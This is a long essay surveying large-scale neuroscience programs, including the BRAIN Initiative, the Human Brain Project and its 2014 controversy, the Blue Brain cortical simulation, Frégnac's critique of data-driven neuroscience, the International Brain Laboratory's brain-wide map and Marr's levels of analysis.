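By late 2017 the initiative was funding more than 400 laboratories and had led to over 260 publications, according to Yuste. That fits the hope of equipping many small groups, though the number of papers is weak evidence of how much anybody understood. It is also hard to tell which advances to credit to the initiative. Private foundations paid for much of the development of Neuropixels, for example, while the initiative helped pay for other large resources, including the wiring diagram of the fly brain.

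The census of cell types is a clearer case. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, a 2018 overview, describes the network that carried out the census as the initiative's largest project up to then, with $250 million planned over five years. In December 2023 the network published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorts cells into about 5,300 clusters by the genes active in them. Like the genome, the atlas is a reference any laboratory can consult, and it helps researchers aim their tools at one kind of cell.

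The number 5,300 depends on how finely one divides the cells. Jorgenson and colleagues had noted that neuroscientists had no agreed definition of a cell type. They expected good working definitions to emerge from the data, but thought theory might be needed to determine how fine a division is required to understand a particular circuit. A cluster of cells with similar gene activity may contain several functional types, or two clusters may do the same job. The atlas is a good starting point for testing these possibilities in individual circuits.

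In 2024, Jason Manley, Vaziri and colleagues used the largest recordings, of up to a million neurons, to ask how many dimensions the activity of the mouse cortex has. Half of the variation lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animal's behavior. This gives some support to the critic in Scientific American, who argued that collective behavior does not depend on most of the microscopic detail. But the total number of dimensions grew as the researchers included more neurons, with no sign of leveling off, and the additional dimensions had no obvious connection to anything the mouse was sensing or doing.

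This finding depended on the tool, because nobody could have made it by recording a few hundred neurons. But recording more neurons will not reveal what the extra dimensions are for. They may serve functions that the experiment didn't require, or they may have little effect on the animal's behavior. *In Silico*, a 2021 commentary, asks how to design a map of brain activity that leads to conclusive understanding, and recommends having several competing theories to test against it. Researchers would need at least one theory of what the extra dimensions do before they could choose a task or an intervention to test it.

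## The Human Brain Project and the 2014 open letter

The Human Brain Project was a European research program that ran from October 2013 to September 2023. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer. The BRAIN Initiative funded new ways to measure the brain, whereas Markram proposed to start from existing measurements. Nine months after the launch, hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the project.

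### From the Blue Brain Project to the EU flagship

Markram made his name as an experimenter. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once with microscopic pipettes, which let researchers study how the synapses between them grow stronger or weaker. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, he later grew frustrated that researchers were publishing tens of thousands of neuroscience studies a year without getting much better at explaining the brain or treating its disorders. Lazebnik had made a similar complaint about cell biology and blamed the field's language. Markram proposed combining the studies' results in one model.

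In 2005 Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), with a supercomputer from IBM. Its first goal was to simulate a rat's cortical column, a block of tissue that some neuroscientists consider a functional unit of the cortex. The method was "bottom-up". Researchers measured the shapes, electrical behavior and synapses of a sample of neurons, wrote equations for each type, placed thousands of copies in a virtual block of tissue, connected them and ran the simulation. They didn't specify what the tissue was for. They expected to understand it afterward by experimenting on the simulation, where they could record every neuron and silence any of them.

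Markram was therefore betting that neuroscience already had enough data to begin and didn't first need a theory of what circuits do. He also thought a failed simulation would be informative. *How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021) quotes him as saying that one could then conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". That is true, but the failure wouldn't show whether the model lacked a measurement or an idea.

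In a 2009 talk, Markram said of simulating the human brain, "We can do it within 10 years." At about the same time, the European Commission was planning a competition for "flagship" projects in new technologies, worth about €1 billion each over ten years. Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said politicians wanted to help European industry catch up. In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts, almost all from outside neuroscience, chose the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene.

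*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the winning proposal's aims of building an integrated computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The public had mostly heard about the simulated brain, but Markram had told an interviewer in 2011 that his team was building "a facility to build brain models" and that the public would find the result rather boring.

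### The crisis

In early 2014 the project's leaders began planning its second, larger phase. At the end of May, the executive committee, made up of Markram and two colleagues, decided to cut cognitive neuroscience from the core program. This part of the project studied abilities such as making decisions and controlling emotions. Its director, Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew on May 30, and Frégnac and Laurent report that all 18 of its principal investigators resigned. The new plan also eliminated research on non-human primates and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases.

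On July 7, 2014, critics sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), organized by Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget. The letter had 154 signatories at first, according to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*. More than 500 scientists had signed within three days, and more than 750 by early September.

The Commission was about to review the project, and the signatories wanted a say in how. They asked for:

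- a panel of respected scientists with varied approaches to neuroscience and no role in running or promoting the project;
- publication of the panel's membership, procedures and conclusions;
- binding recommendations on whether the project and each of its parts should continue, and with how much money;
- a steering committee, independent of the project, that would include at least one member of the panel.

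If the Commission could not secure this, the signatories wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants to individual investigators. They also pledged not to apply for "partnering projects". This was a serious threat, because the Commission was paying only half of the planned €100 million a year and expected most of the rest to come through such projects.

Markram replied that the critics were a minority of the project's participants and that accusations of poor transparency were "entirely groundless". Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who led the computing section, suggested that biologists were less accustomed to projects of this size than physicists were. In its answer of July 18, which Castano (2014) reposted in *Human European Brain Project*, the Commission described the central aim as a "world-class experimental facility" and asked everyone to wait for the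 review.

That autumn the project's board started a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research center in Germany. On February 26, 2015, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee. A 22-member board later replaced it. The mediation committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. In its March report, the committee recommended setting a few concrete objectives that the project could reach in time, bringing back cognitive neuroscience, and awarding part of the budget through open competitions. The project accepted these recommendations, and Markram lost his place in the executive leadership.

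### Complaints about management and complaints about science

The mediators found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and therefore how the project divided its money among 112 institutions. Several board members' own projects benefited from these decisions. Markram also belonged to all of the advisory boards while reporting to them. These would be faults even in a scientifically sound project. Critics often contrasted the project with the graphene flagship, which spread power among many groups and caused little controversy. But the graphene project also had a clearer task, developing uses for a known material, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the trouble came from bad management.

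The main scientific complaint, as Frégnac and Laurent put it, was that "there are no formulated biological hypotheses for these simulations to test". Richard Frackowiak, one of the project's directors, had called the project "a CERN for the brain", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Frégnac and Laurent answered that physicists at CERN share large instruments to collect new data and test carefully constructed hypotheses.

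Without a hypothesis, modelers have no obvious way to decide how much detail to include, because that depends on the question they are studying. Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures—Like the Human Brain Project* gives the example of a drug that acts on the brain's chemical signals. A researcher studying the drug might have to simulate molecules, while one studying how networks produce thought might need to simulate only cells. Eve Marder, an adviser to the BRAIN Initiative, added that builders of a huge bottom-up model will have to make up many of its details, and that the result would be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong".

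Other scientific objections were about data. Frégnac and Laurent also complained that there was no detailed connectome to guide the simulations, a gap that better measurement can fill. So the critics thought the field lacked both the measurements and the ideas that this project needed.

The signatures on the open letter are weaker evidence of neuroscientists' views on data and concepts than their number suggests. The letter never mentions hypotheses. Its signatories called the project's approach "overly narrow" and questioned its goals, but most of their specific demands concerned the project's review and management. A neuroscientist who believed that the field mainly needed more data could still have signed because of the conflicts of interest, or from fear that the project would take money from other research.

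Supporters of simulation later made a more modest case. In *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations*, Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argued that large simulations will probably be indispensable for connecting the activity of single neurons to that of whole brain systems. They wanted several simulators at different levels of detail. Researchers would use them to propose a model of a network, predict what electrodes and scanners should record, and revise the model when the prediction fails. This largely answers the complaint about hypotheses, because each user supplies a hypothesis to test, but it also means giving up the hope that understanding will emerge from assembling the parts.

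### The 2015 simulation of rat cortex

The Blue Brain Project published its first major result in October 2015, ten years after it began. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a simulation of a piece of the cortex that processes touch in two-week-old rats. The piece was about the size of a grain of sand (0.29 cubic millimeters) and contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses.

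The team had recorded more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 had taken up enough stain to be sorted by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of them digitally. Using these neurons and published reports, the team identified 55 types. Many neurons of the same shape respond differently to an electric current, so the team divided the types further by firing pattern, into 207. Each virtual neuron followed equations like those of Hodgkin and Huxley, with 13 classes of channels that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

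With 55 types of neuron, there are 3,025 possible pairings of a sending type with a receiving type, and experimenters had studied only a small number of them. Markram and colleagues used rules to fill the gaps. They placed the traced neurons in the virtual tissue and found about 640 million points where an axon came close enough to a dendrite to form a synapse. This was far too many, so an algorithm removed points until the spacing of synapses along axons and the number of synapses in each connection matched known values, leaving about 6 percent of them. Where nobody had measured a connection's strength, the team used the average for its broad class, such as excitatory neurons acting on inhibitory ones.

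One check on the result was the total number of synapses, including those from fibers originating elsewhere in the brain. The reconstruction gave 184 million, and a separate estimate from electron microscopy gave 182 million. The match is impressive, though the first figure relied on a published value for how densely synapses cover a dendrite.

Markram and colleagues wrote that the simulation reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". This is accurate for the activity of the whole network, but they had adjusted its parts. The virtual synapses' responses were too weak at first, and the team concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated synaptic strength. They raised the values about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones until the responses matched. They then tested the correction on ten connection types not used in the adjustment, and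 found a moderate correlation of 0.6 between the simulated and measured responses.

The best evidence for the simulation is a prediction about calcium. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in fluid with about twice as much calcium as in a living brain. At that higher level, the virtual neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The researchers then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the same change. The simulation suggested that this happens because lower calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. To explore this balance, the team silenced different layers of the virtual tissue. Silencing the upper layers pushed the network toward bursting, and silencing the deeper layers had the opposite effect.

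The team also compared the simulation, without further adjustment, with published recordings from living animals. When they simulated a touch to a single whisker, most neurons that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as in real rats. Fewer neurons reduced their firing in the simulation than in the animals.

These results show that researchers can fill many gaps in sparse data and get activity that looks realistic, but it is less clear that they needed so much detail. Frégnac points out that other large models had produced similar spontaneous activity with much less biological realism, and that simple formulas for the release of chemical signals controlled how excitable the Blue Brain network was. The calcium result explains a change in the state of the tissue, but not how a rat uses this tissue to recognize what it is touching.

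### The imitation game

Years earlier, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* had called Blue Brain's lack of a clear criterion for success a potentially fatal flaw. Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed a criterion in a commentary published alongside the 2015 simulation. They adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In their version, a trained observer sees the response to some input and has to decide whether it came from living tissue or the simulation.

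Researchers can also use the game to find out which details matter. For example, the dendrites of some large cortical neurons amplify signals rather than just passing them along. A researcher could remove the amplification from the simulation and show an expert the firing rates before and after. If the expert can't tell the difference, the simulation doesn't need it to explain firing rates. *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (Bownds, 2015) quotes Koch and Buice's rule that modelers should add a mechanism only if a trained observer can detect its effect on a specific set of measurements.

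Koch and Buice noted that the Blue Brain model already left out a great deal of detail. In a real neuron, tens of thousands of individual channel proteins open and close at random, while the model's equations describe only their smooth average. If an observer can't tell the two apart by their firing rates, what individual molecules do seems irrelevant at that level. Markram and colleagues had suggested that their work pointed to the minimum data needed to model the cortex, but Koch and Buice found no rigorous argument in it for that level of detail.

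The game is a good way to simplify a model, but its result depends on what the observer may measure. Frégnac gives the example of inhibition that keeps a neuron silent by canceling its excitation. If the observer sees only spikes, this neuron looks the same as one that is resting, although the two would react differently to new input. The choice of which measurements count depends on what the model is supposed to explain. Koch and Buice made a similar point about weather forecasting, which works from a precise question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow.

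A simulation could also win Koch and Buice's game without anyone understanding how it works. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) warned that a model containing as much detail as possible could be almost as hard to understand as the brain. In Koch and Buice's proposal, researchers gain understanding by removing mechanisms and seeing what changes. Blue Brain made this easier, because many of these mechanisms could not be removed from living tissue.

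### What the project achieved

The Human Brain Project received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. More than 500 scientists took part and published over 3,000 papers, but they did not simulate a human brain.

The Human Brain Project's main product was EBRAINS, an online platform with more than 160 software tools that work together, along with shared datasets, models and access to supercomputers. It includes an atlas of about 200 brain areas, mapped from thin slices of donated brains. Using the atlas, researchers identified six previously unknown areas of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

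The project's most advanced medical application is for epilepsy. Researchers combine a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model to estimate where seizures begin, so that surgeons know what to remove. A trial that started in 2019 recruited 356 patients at 11 French hospitals to test whether this makes surgery more successful. The model was built to answer a specific question, and it owes little to Markram's original method because it represents the average activity of whole brain regions instead of individual cells.

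Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts, wrote a very favorable ten-year assessment of the project for the European Commission. They treated the research infrastructure, EBRAINS, as the project's objective and judged success largely by what it built and how many people used it. By the end, EBRAINS had users at 1,491 institutions, and the project had led to 12 new companies. The project exceeded its targets on 9 of 15 performance indicators, especially those for institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data to it. The panel also credited the project with advancing knowledge of the brain, but conceded that work on connecting the smallest scales to behavior "is still in its early phase".

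The critics wanted new ideas about how the brain works. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left the project after signing the open letter, said he would expect a ten-year project "to produce a conceptual breakthrough" and that this one had not. David Hansel, another signatory, said the project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer. Frégnac, who had stayed in the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." John Ngai, the director of the BRAIN Initiative, defended collecting data without a hypothesis when the route to a major goal is uncertain, and called EBRAINS a valuable tool.

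The assessment gives good evidence that the project built something useful, since laboratories are unlikely to adopt a platform that doesn't help them. But user numbers don't measure whether anyone understands the brain better, and the critics' standard is the relevant one for that question. The project is also only a partial test of Markram's bet. The team never had a human connectome or a complete simulation, so nobody knows what a finished one would have revealed. The simulated piece of rat cortex is the closest anyone came during the dispute, and its clearest success came when the researchers had a specific question, about calcium, and could check the answer in real tissue.

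The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. In 2025 Markram and former colleagues launched the Open Brain Institute, a nonprofit that gives other researchers access to its models and software. The European Commission rejected a €38 million application for EBRAINS in March 2023, then reopened the competition and awarded that sum for 2024 to 2026. According to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, the purpose of this last period is to turn the platform into a sustainable infrastructure.

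## Frégnac's critique of industrial-scale neuroscience and the funding of theory

In October 2017, the French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac published an essay in Science on the industrialization of neuroscience, meaning very large programs that collect brain data or simulate brains to a common plan. Frégnac had coordinated the biology in a series of European consortia for almost 15 years, then joined the Human Brain Project for its first phase. Frégnac (2018), in *“Big Data” and Industrialisation of Neurosciences*, restated the argument for a French journal, and he developed it in further essays in 2021 and 2023. Together they make five claims:

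1. Data about the brain are growing much faster than the concepts needed to interpret them.
2. The available techniques increasingly determine which questions neuroscientists ask.
3. Sponsors fund large projects because of what the projects promise.
4. These projects take money from smaller work that starts from a hypothesis.
5. Neuroscientists should identify what is holding them back before anyone industrializes the field.

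Frégnac's closing recommendation is a judgment about strategy. His other claims are at least partly factual, though he supports them mainly with examples.

### Data, techniques and promises

Frégnac wrote in Science that the field had "an overflow of data without definite strategies to convert it into knowledge". Ben-Ari (2017) quotes this line with approval in *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*. The growth of data is easy to document, but nobody can count concepts, so comparing the growth of the two depends on how valuable one thinks the new ideas are.

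The complaint also predates large-scale data collection. According to *Radical embodied cognitive neuroscience*, Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski already described neuroscience as "data rich, but theory poor" in the early 1990s, when many laboratories still recorded one neuron at a time. So the big projects can't have created the imbalance, though they may have made it worse. The complaint might also seem right no matter how much data the field had.

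Some researchers share Frégnac's worry without blaming concepts. The Columbia University statistician Cunningham and a colleague wrote in 2017 that simply collecting data was no longer among the major bottlenecks, which would be as true of a field that lacked good analysis as of one that lacked concepts. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, is closer to Frégnac. He writes in The Transmitter's *Future watch* that the early hope of getting direct insight from more data has failed because of complexity, and he asks for a heavier focus on theory.

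Frégnac's evidence that techniques determine research questions is mostly about which animals researchers study. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), he complains that the Human Brain Project concentrated on rodents and that researchers then applied ideas about rodent brains to humans too freely. He wants laboratories to choose a species for its behavior and mental abilities, and to first develop any tools they lack for studying it.

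But researchers have long chosen animals for convenience, sometimes with excellent results. Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the squid because one of its axons is thick enough to put an electrode inside, and researchers now use equations like theirs for neurons in many other animals. Choosing a convenient animal is a problem only when the animal lacks something needed to answer the research question.

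Frégnac describes an "economy of promises", in which projects are funded for their expected results as if those results were certain. A ten-year deadline helps because it feels urgent but is distant enough that new technology might make the plan work. If the project falls short, its leaders can blame a lack of money or cooperation. By then the sponsors have spent too much to admit failure easily, so Frégnac calls such a project "doomed to succeed".

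Part of this can be checked. Many of the Human Brain Project's objectives changed during the project, and the European Commission often changed the reviewers between phases, so nobody judged the whole project by one standard. By 2021, the official end point of Markram's Blue Brain Project had moved to 2050. The sponsors' motives are harder to establish, and Frégnac himself lists other reasons for the European flagships, including a wish to bring disciplines together.

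Some large projects deliver most of what they promise. The graphene flagship, which won the same competition as the Human Brain Project, had delivered 60 to 70 percent of the specific applications it promised, according to its final report. Frégnac thinks it succeeded because it was purely technological and its leaders organized it like an industrial project. So the main problem with the Human Brain Project was that nobody knew how to do what it had promised, rather than the fact that it made promises.

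Frégnac wants neuroscientists to identify the bottlenecks first. In *Industrialisation of neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, a December talk in Lyon, Frégnac (2017) asked what the conceptual bottlenecks would be, whether or not the technology was feasible. For simulations, one is how much detail to include, which a faster computer does not settle. Six years later, he wrote that neuroscientists still hadn't decided even whether spikes alone were enough.

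The recommendation's weakness is that researchers often discover a bottleneck by running into it. Frégnac partly concedes this. Although he doubted Markram's method, he and many colleagues thought such extensive exploration might uncover something unexpected, and he credits the project with giving scientists time to learn "what does not work". His advice is therefore most persuasive for projects so expensive that a field will get only one attempt.

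### Did large projects take money from theory?

Frégnac wrote in 2021 that the Human Brain Project had "swallowed" most of the supranational funding for brain science in Europe. He gave no totals, and the claim depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If the project had lost the flagship competition, the money would probably have gone to another of the six technology proposals rather than to small neuroscience laboratories.

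The project received roughly €200 million from sources other than the EU. That money is a more plausible loss to other research, since national agencies and universities might have spent some of it on other neuroscience.

There is better evidence that theory lost out inside the project. According to Frégnac, theorists clashed with Markram over the plan in 2011, and two groups of leading theory centers, in Germany and Britain, withdrew just before the grant began. Early plans set aside 7 to 8 percent of the budget (€70 million to €80 million) for administration, about as much as for the entire division of theoretical neuroscience. The project filled 52 well-paid administrative positions at the start. Its scientists had shorter contracts on average than scientists on ordinary research grants, even though the project was to last ten years. In France, for example, employment rules led institutions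 to limit postdoctoral contracts to two years.

Frégnac is not neutral here, because he had been a coordinator of two of the medium-sized consortia, FACETS and BrainScaleS, that he says were diluted when they merged with Markram's partners. But the budget figures don't depend on his view of the merger.

Theory did much better outside the Human Brain Project. Beginning in 2004, Germany's research ministry put more than €200 million into the Bernstein network, a group of computational neuroscience centers, which study the brain with mathematical models and simulations. That is about half of what the EU paid for the whole Human Brain Project, though some of the money went to applications such as brain-machine interfaces rather than to theory in the narrow sense. Frégnac calls the network a success unique in European life sciences and gives much of the credit to the persistence of one ministry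 official, Christiane Buchholz.

Private foundations were funding theory before the large projects began, and theory gained new funders while those projects were running. In 1994, the Sloan Foundation started centers for theoretical neurobiology at five American institutions, and the Swartz Foundation later joined it. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation set up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London in 1998. In 2014, the Simons Foundation started the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain, which brings theorists and experimenters together. The BRAIN Initiative has also awarded grants for theory and data analysis.

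These programs are evidence against the idea that big projects left theorists without support, though they don't show whether theory's share of all neuroscience funding rose or fell. Frégnac's charge is strongest as a criticism of how one consortium divided its budget.

### The International Brain Laboratory

In September 2017, 21 laboratories in the United States and Europe launched the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that studies how mice make a single kind of decision. Scientific American's *Researchers Unite in Quest for “Standard Model” of the Brain* reported that the Wellcome Trust and the Simons Foundation had committed more than $13 million over five years, about 2 percent of what the Human Brain Project received. The consortium's founders included Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget, who had organized the 2014 open letter against the Human Brain Project. Frégnac later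 cited the consortium as an example of how to build an effective team.

*An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017) explains that each laboratory usually designs its own task, defines brain regions in its own way and writes its own analysis. Even when two laboratories study nominally the same task, small differences in method can cause disputes when they compare results. More money for separate laboratories would not solve this problem. The consortium's founders therefore planned to use one task, the same equipment and shared software, and to have a second laboratory repeat each recording.

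Theorists belonged to the consortium from the beginning and were to help conceive, design and interpret the experiments. In Frégnac's view, physicists work this way but data-driven brain projects fail to. The consortium's stated goal was "a unified brain-wide theory of a complex behavior".

In one respect the consortium did what Frégnac warns against. Its founders chose mice partly because so many genetic tools, atlases and databases exist for them. A member of the consortium told Leiden University (2025) that mouse brains are also smooth, which makes it easier to insert a probe.

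A mouse in the experiment sits in front of a screen with its head held still and its front paws on a small Lego wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right, and the mouse has to turn the wheel to bring the patch to the center. If it succeeds, it gets a drop of water. If it turns the wheel the wrong way, it hears a burst of noise and has to wait.

The researchers made some patches faint and others invisible. After the first 90 trials, they made the patch four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, then switched the favored side every 20 to 100 trials without signaling the change. When the patch was invisible, the mice chose correctly 58.7 percent of the time. They had evidently learned something about the odds, although a mouse that always knew the favored side would have scored about 80 percent. The design lets researchers study how an animal combines what it sees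 with what it expects.

### How widely decision signals are spread

The main results appeared eight years after the launch. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, with 699 Neuropixels probe insertions covering 279 brain areas.

The researchers reported 621,733 neurons, but this count includes many signals that mix the spikes of several cells. Only 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those, from 201 regions. Most experiments used two probes at a time, so the researchers built the map from many partial recordings. They could match brain regions across mice, but not individual neurons.

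For each region, the team trained a statistical model to predict from the neurons' firing which side the patch was on, or which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel. This can mislead because a mouse usually turns toward the correct side, so a neuron that responds to the patch will also seem to predict the choice. The team therefore also compared trials that differed only in the patch's side or only in the mouse's choice.

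Signals about the patch spread through the brain in roughly the textbook order. They reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42. Some regions of the midbrain and hindbrain, nearer the spinal cord, followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished a patch on the left from one on the right, perhaps partly because many visual neurons respond to other parts of the screen.

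Signals about the coming choice were more widespread. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the firing of 4 percent of neurons was related to the direction the mouse would choose. They were in the cortex, where many earlier studies of decisions had looked, and also in the thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals were outside the cortex. After the choice, the team could tell from almost any region whether the mouse had received its reward. They could also estimate the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions.

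Many brain regions contained some neurons whose activity before movement was related to the choice, but the great majority of neurons showed no detectable relation to it. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, one of the institutes involved, therefore gave the wrong impression of these signals when its announcement said that decision-making activity had "lit up the brain".

Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behavior, which goes a little too far. The recordings show that choice signals extend beyond a few systems, but a region can carry such a signal without helping to make the decision. It might receive a copy of a movement command from elsewhere. The researchers note that other laboratories have silenced regions with decision-related activity and sometimes seen little effect on behavior. They also acknowledge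 that their own data can't show what each system contributes.

The reward signals are also ambiguous. When the mouse received water, activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with its licking, so much of that activity probably reflected movement rather than the value of the water. To separate the two, the researchers suggest stimulating the brain's dopamine system directly, which would reward the mouse without giving it anything to lick.

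### What members and outsiders say was learned

The International Brain Laboratory (2025) presented the map as a challenge to the traditional hierarchical view, in which information passes through a series of specialized regions. The evidence is mixed. The visual signals arrived in sequence, and smaller studies had already found choice signals in the cortex and several deeper structures. The new results add parts of the hindbrain and cerebellum that respond at similar times, and let researchers compare all these regions during the same behavior.

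Outside experts praised the data more than any new idea. The Spanish neuroscientist Juan Lerma told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the studies were of "unquestionable quality" and that the consortium had been extremely rigorous in making the results repeatable. Paul Glimcher of New York University told CNN that the dataset was the largest anyone had imagined at this scale (Weisberger, *In groundbreaking study, researchers publish brain map showing how decisions are made*).

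The founders hoped for a unified theory, but the main product so far is data. Meshulam and colleagues call their analysis an "initial appraisal" and offer the data as a starting point for others. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the founders always planned to make the map first and then let junior researchers lead projects with their own hypotheses. But it is a reason to doubt that bringing in theorists early will by itself produce concepts, even though their involvement may have led to a better experiment, with a task that separates seeing from expecting.

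### The case for standardized, shared data

The best reply to Frégnac is that some disputes last because nobody has measured the competing possibilities in the same way. Suppose one laboratory finds choice signals in the frontal cortex of mice sorting smells, and another finds them in the midbrain of mice watching a screen. Neither laboratory can tell which region's signals are stronger or come first, and many more studies of the same kind might not help. The consortium could compare the regions directly, and it could also check whether its laboratories differed, because they all recorded from one common location in every mouse.

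Frégnac's own account of the Human Brain Project supports this reply. The project tried to combine old recordings that laboratories had made under very different conditions. Often nobody had written those conditions down in a usable form, and they could not be reconstructed later. Standards are therefore much more useful if laboratories agree on them before an experiment. In *Putting big data to good use in neuroscience*, Sejnowski, Churchland and Movshon (2014) had already argued that neuroscientists needed ways to standardize and combine their data, along with a central role for theorists. Two of the three had used the phrase "data rich, but theory poor" some twenty years earlier, so they evidently saw large datasets and theory as compatible.

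Other researchers are reusing the consortium's data. No laboratory recorded every region of any one mouse, and *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) addresses this gap with a model that learns from 20 of the mice, each with three to seven areas recorded at once. To test it, the researchers hid one recorded area in each mouse and had the model infer its activity. This is possible only because all the mice were doing the same task. *BrainWideBench* (2026) uses the map to compare how well models trained on some animals carry over to others.

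This kind of reuse saves a lot of work, but in these examples it has so far helped predict neural activity, not explain it. Some neuroscientists also doubt that sharing everything is worth the effort. In Science Nordic's *Big data* (2016), Florian Engert, who studies zebrafish, calls the drive to curate and distribute massive datasets "ill placed". He would rather improve the algorithms that extract useful information and have scientists pick out the relevant data before sharing them. That depends on scientists agreeing about what is relevant, and a researcher studying licking might need exactly the recordings that a vision researcher would throw away.

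### Ways to fund theory

Frégnac proposes a different kind of flagship project, in which 10 to 20 teams of 5 to 20 laboratories each would work on "hard problems" that the scientific community has agreed on. A separate group of theorists would work full time on combining the results into a framework that makes testable predictions. Funding would last ten years, and the same experts would review the project throughout. At the upper end this would involve 400 laboratories, so it would need much of the coordination that went wrong before. Its advantage is that the laboratories would collect data to answer a question they had already chosen, and the theorists would be responsible for interpreting the results.

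Permanent centers for theory, like those of the Bernstein network, are a safer choice for a funder who doesn't know which question to choose. Theorists there can work with many laboratories and drop an idea that isn't working without ending a billion-euro project. They can also train students, which matters if neuroscience is short of people who can think mathematically about the brain. The risk is that the theorists lose touch with experiments, which is why the Simons Foundation and the BRAIN Initiative have paid for theorists and experimenters to work together.

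A funder could also spread the money over many small grants, especially to young scientists. In the United States, the average age at which researchers win their first major independent NIH grant rose from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020, according to an essay in The Transmitter, which raises the concern that scientists spend those years working on the previous generation's ideas. Frégnac wrote in Science that innovation comes more often from unpredictable breaks with the past than from industrialized research. None of these small grants could pay for recording 279 brain areas, but if he is right, it makes sense to back many people with different ideas.

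The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* argues instead for a private institute with permanent scientists and engineers, and with milestones. Permanent positions would avoid the short contracts that hurt the Human Brain Project. Milestones work well for developing a probe or a database, but Frégnac found that performance indicators were poorly suited to the Human Brain Project's basic research. It is also hard to see what would count as the halfway point in developing a new concept.

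The International Brain Laboratory has since begun offering a cheaper compromise. Its engineers maintain the databases and software its member laboratories share, and the Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025) invited outside researchers to apply for the engineers' help with processing, analyzing and displaying data. A small laboratory can then pursue its own hypothesis using tools it could not have built alone.

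## Marr's levels of analysis, tested on how animals locate sounds

Frégnac wanted neuroscientists to put more effort into theory. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) used the word more specifically, to mean an account of the problem that a part of the brain solves. Marr thought researchers should work this out before trying to understand the neurons. How animals locate sounds is a good test of this advice, because a psychologist proposed a circuit for it in 1948, about forty years before anyone found one in a brain.

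### Three levels and a cash register

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the book *Vision*, used a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels of analysis. The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds up prices. To explain why it adds instead of multiplying, Marr listed what shoppers expect of a bill:

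- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price the same.
- The order in which the cashier takes the goods doesn't affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr argued that an operation that follows these rules has to be addition, so addition is the right thing for the register to compute.

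The middle level covers how the cash register represents numbers (the representation) and the steps it follows to add them (the algorithm). Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device, which can vary while the algorithm stays the same. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register's transistors. Two programmers built a machine from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that ran a standard procedure for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

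Different algorithms can solve the same problem, and different devices can run the same algorithm, an example of multiple realizability. Marr therefore described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely".

### Flight and feathers

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. A researcher could describe every part of a feather without learning why wings have the shape they do, because the explanation is how air flows around the wing. Someone who knows aerodynamics can work out what the feather contributes to flight.

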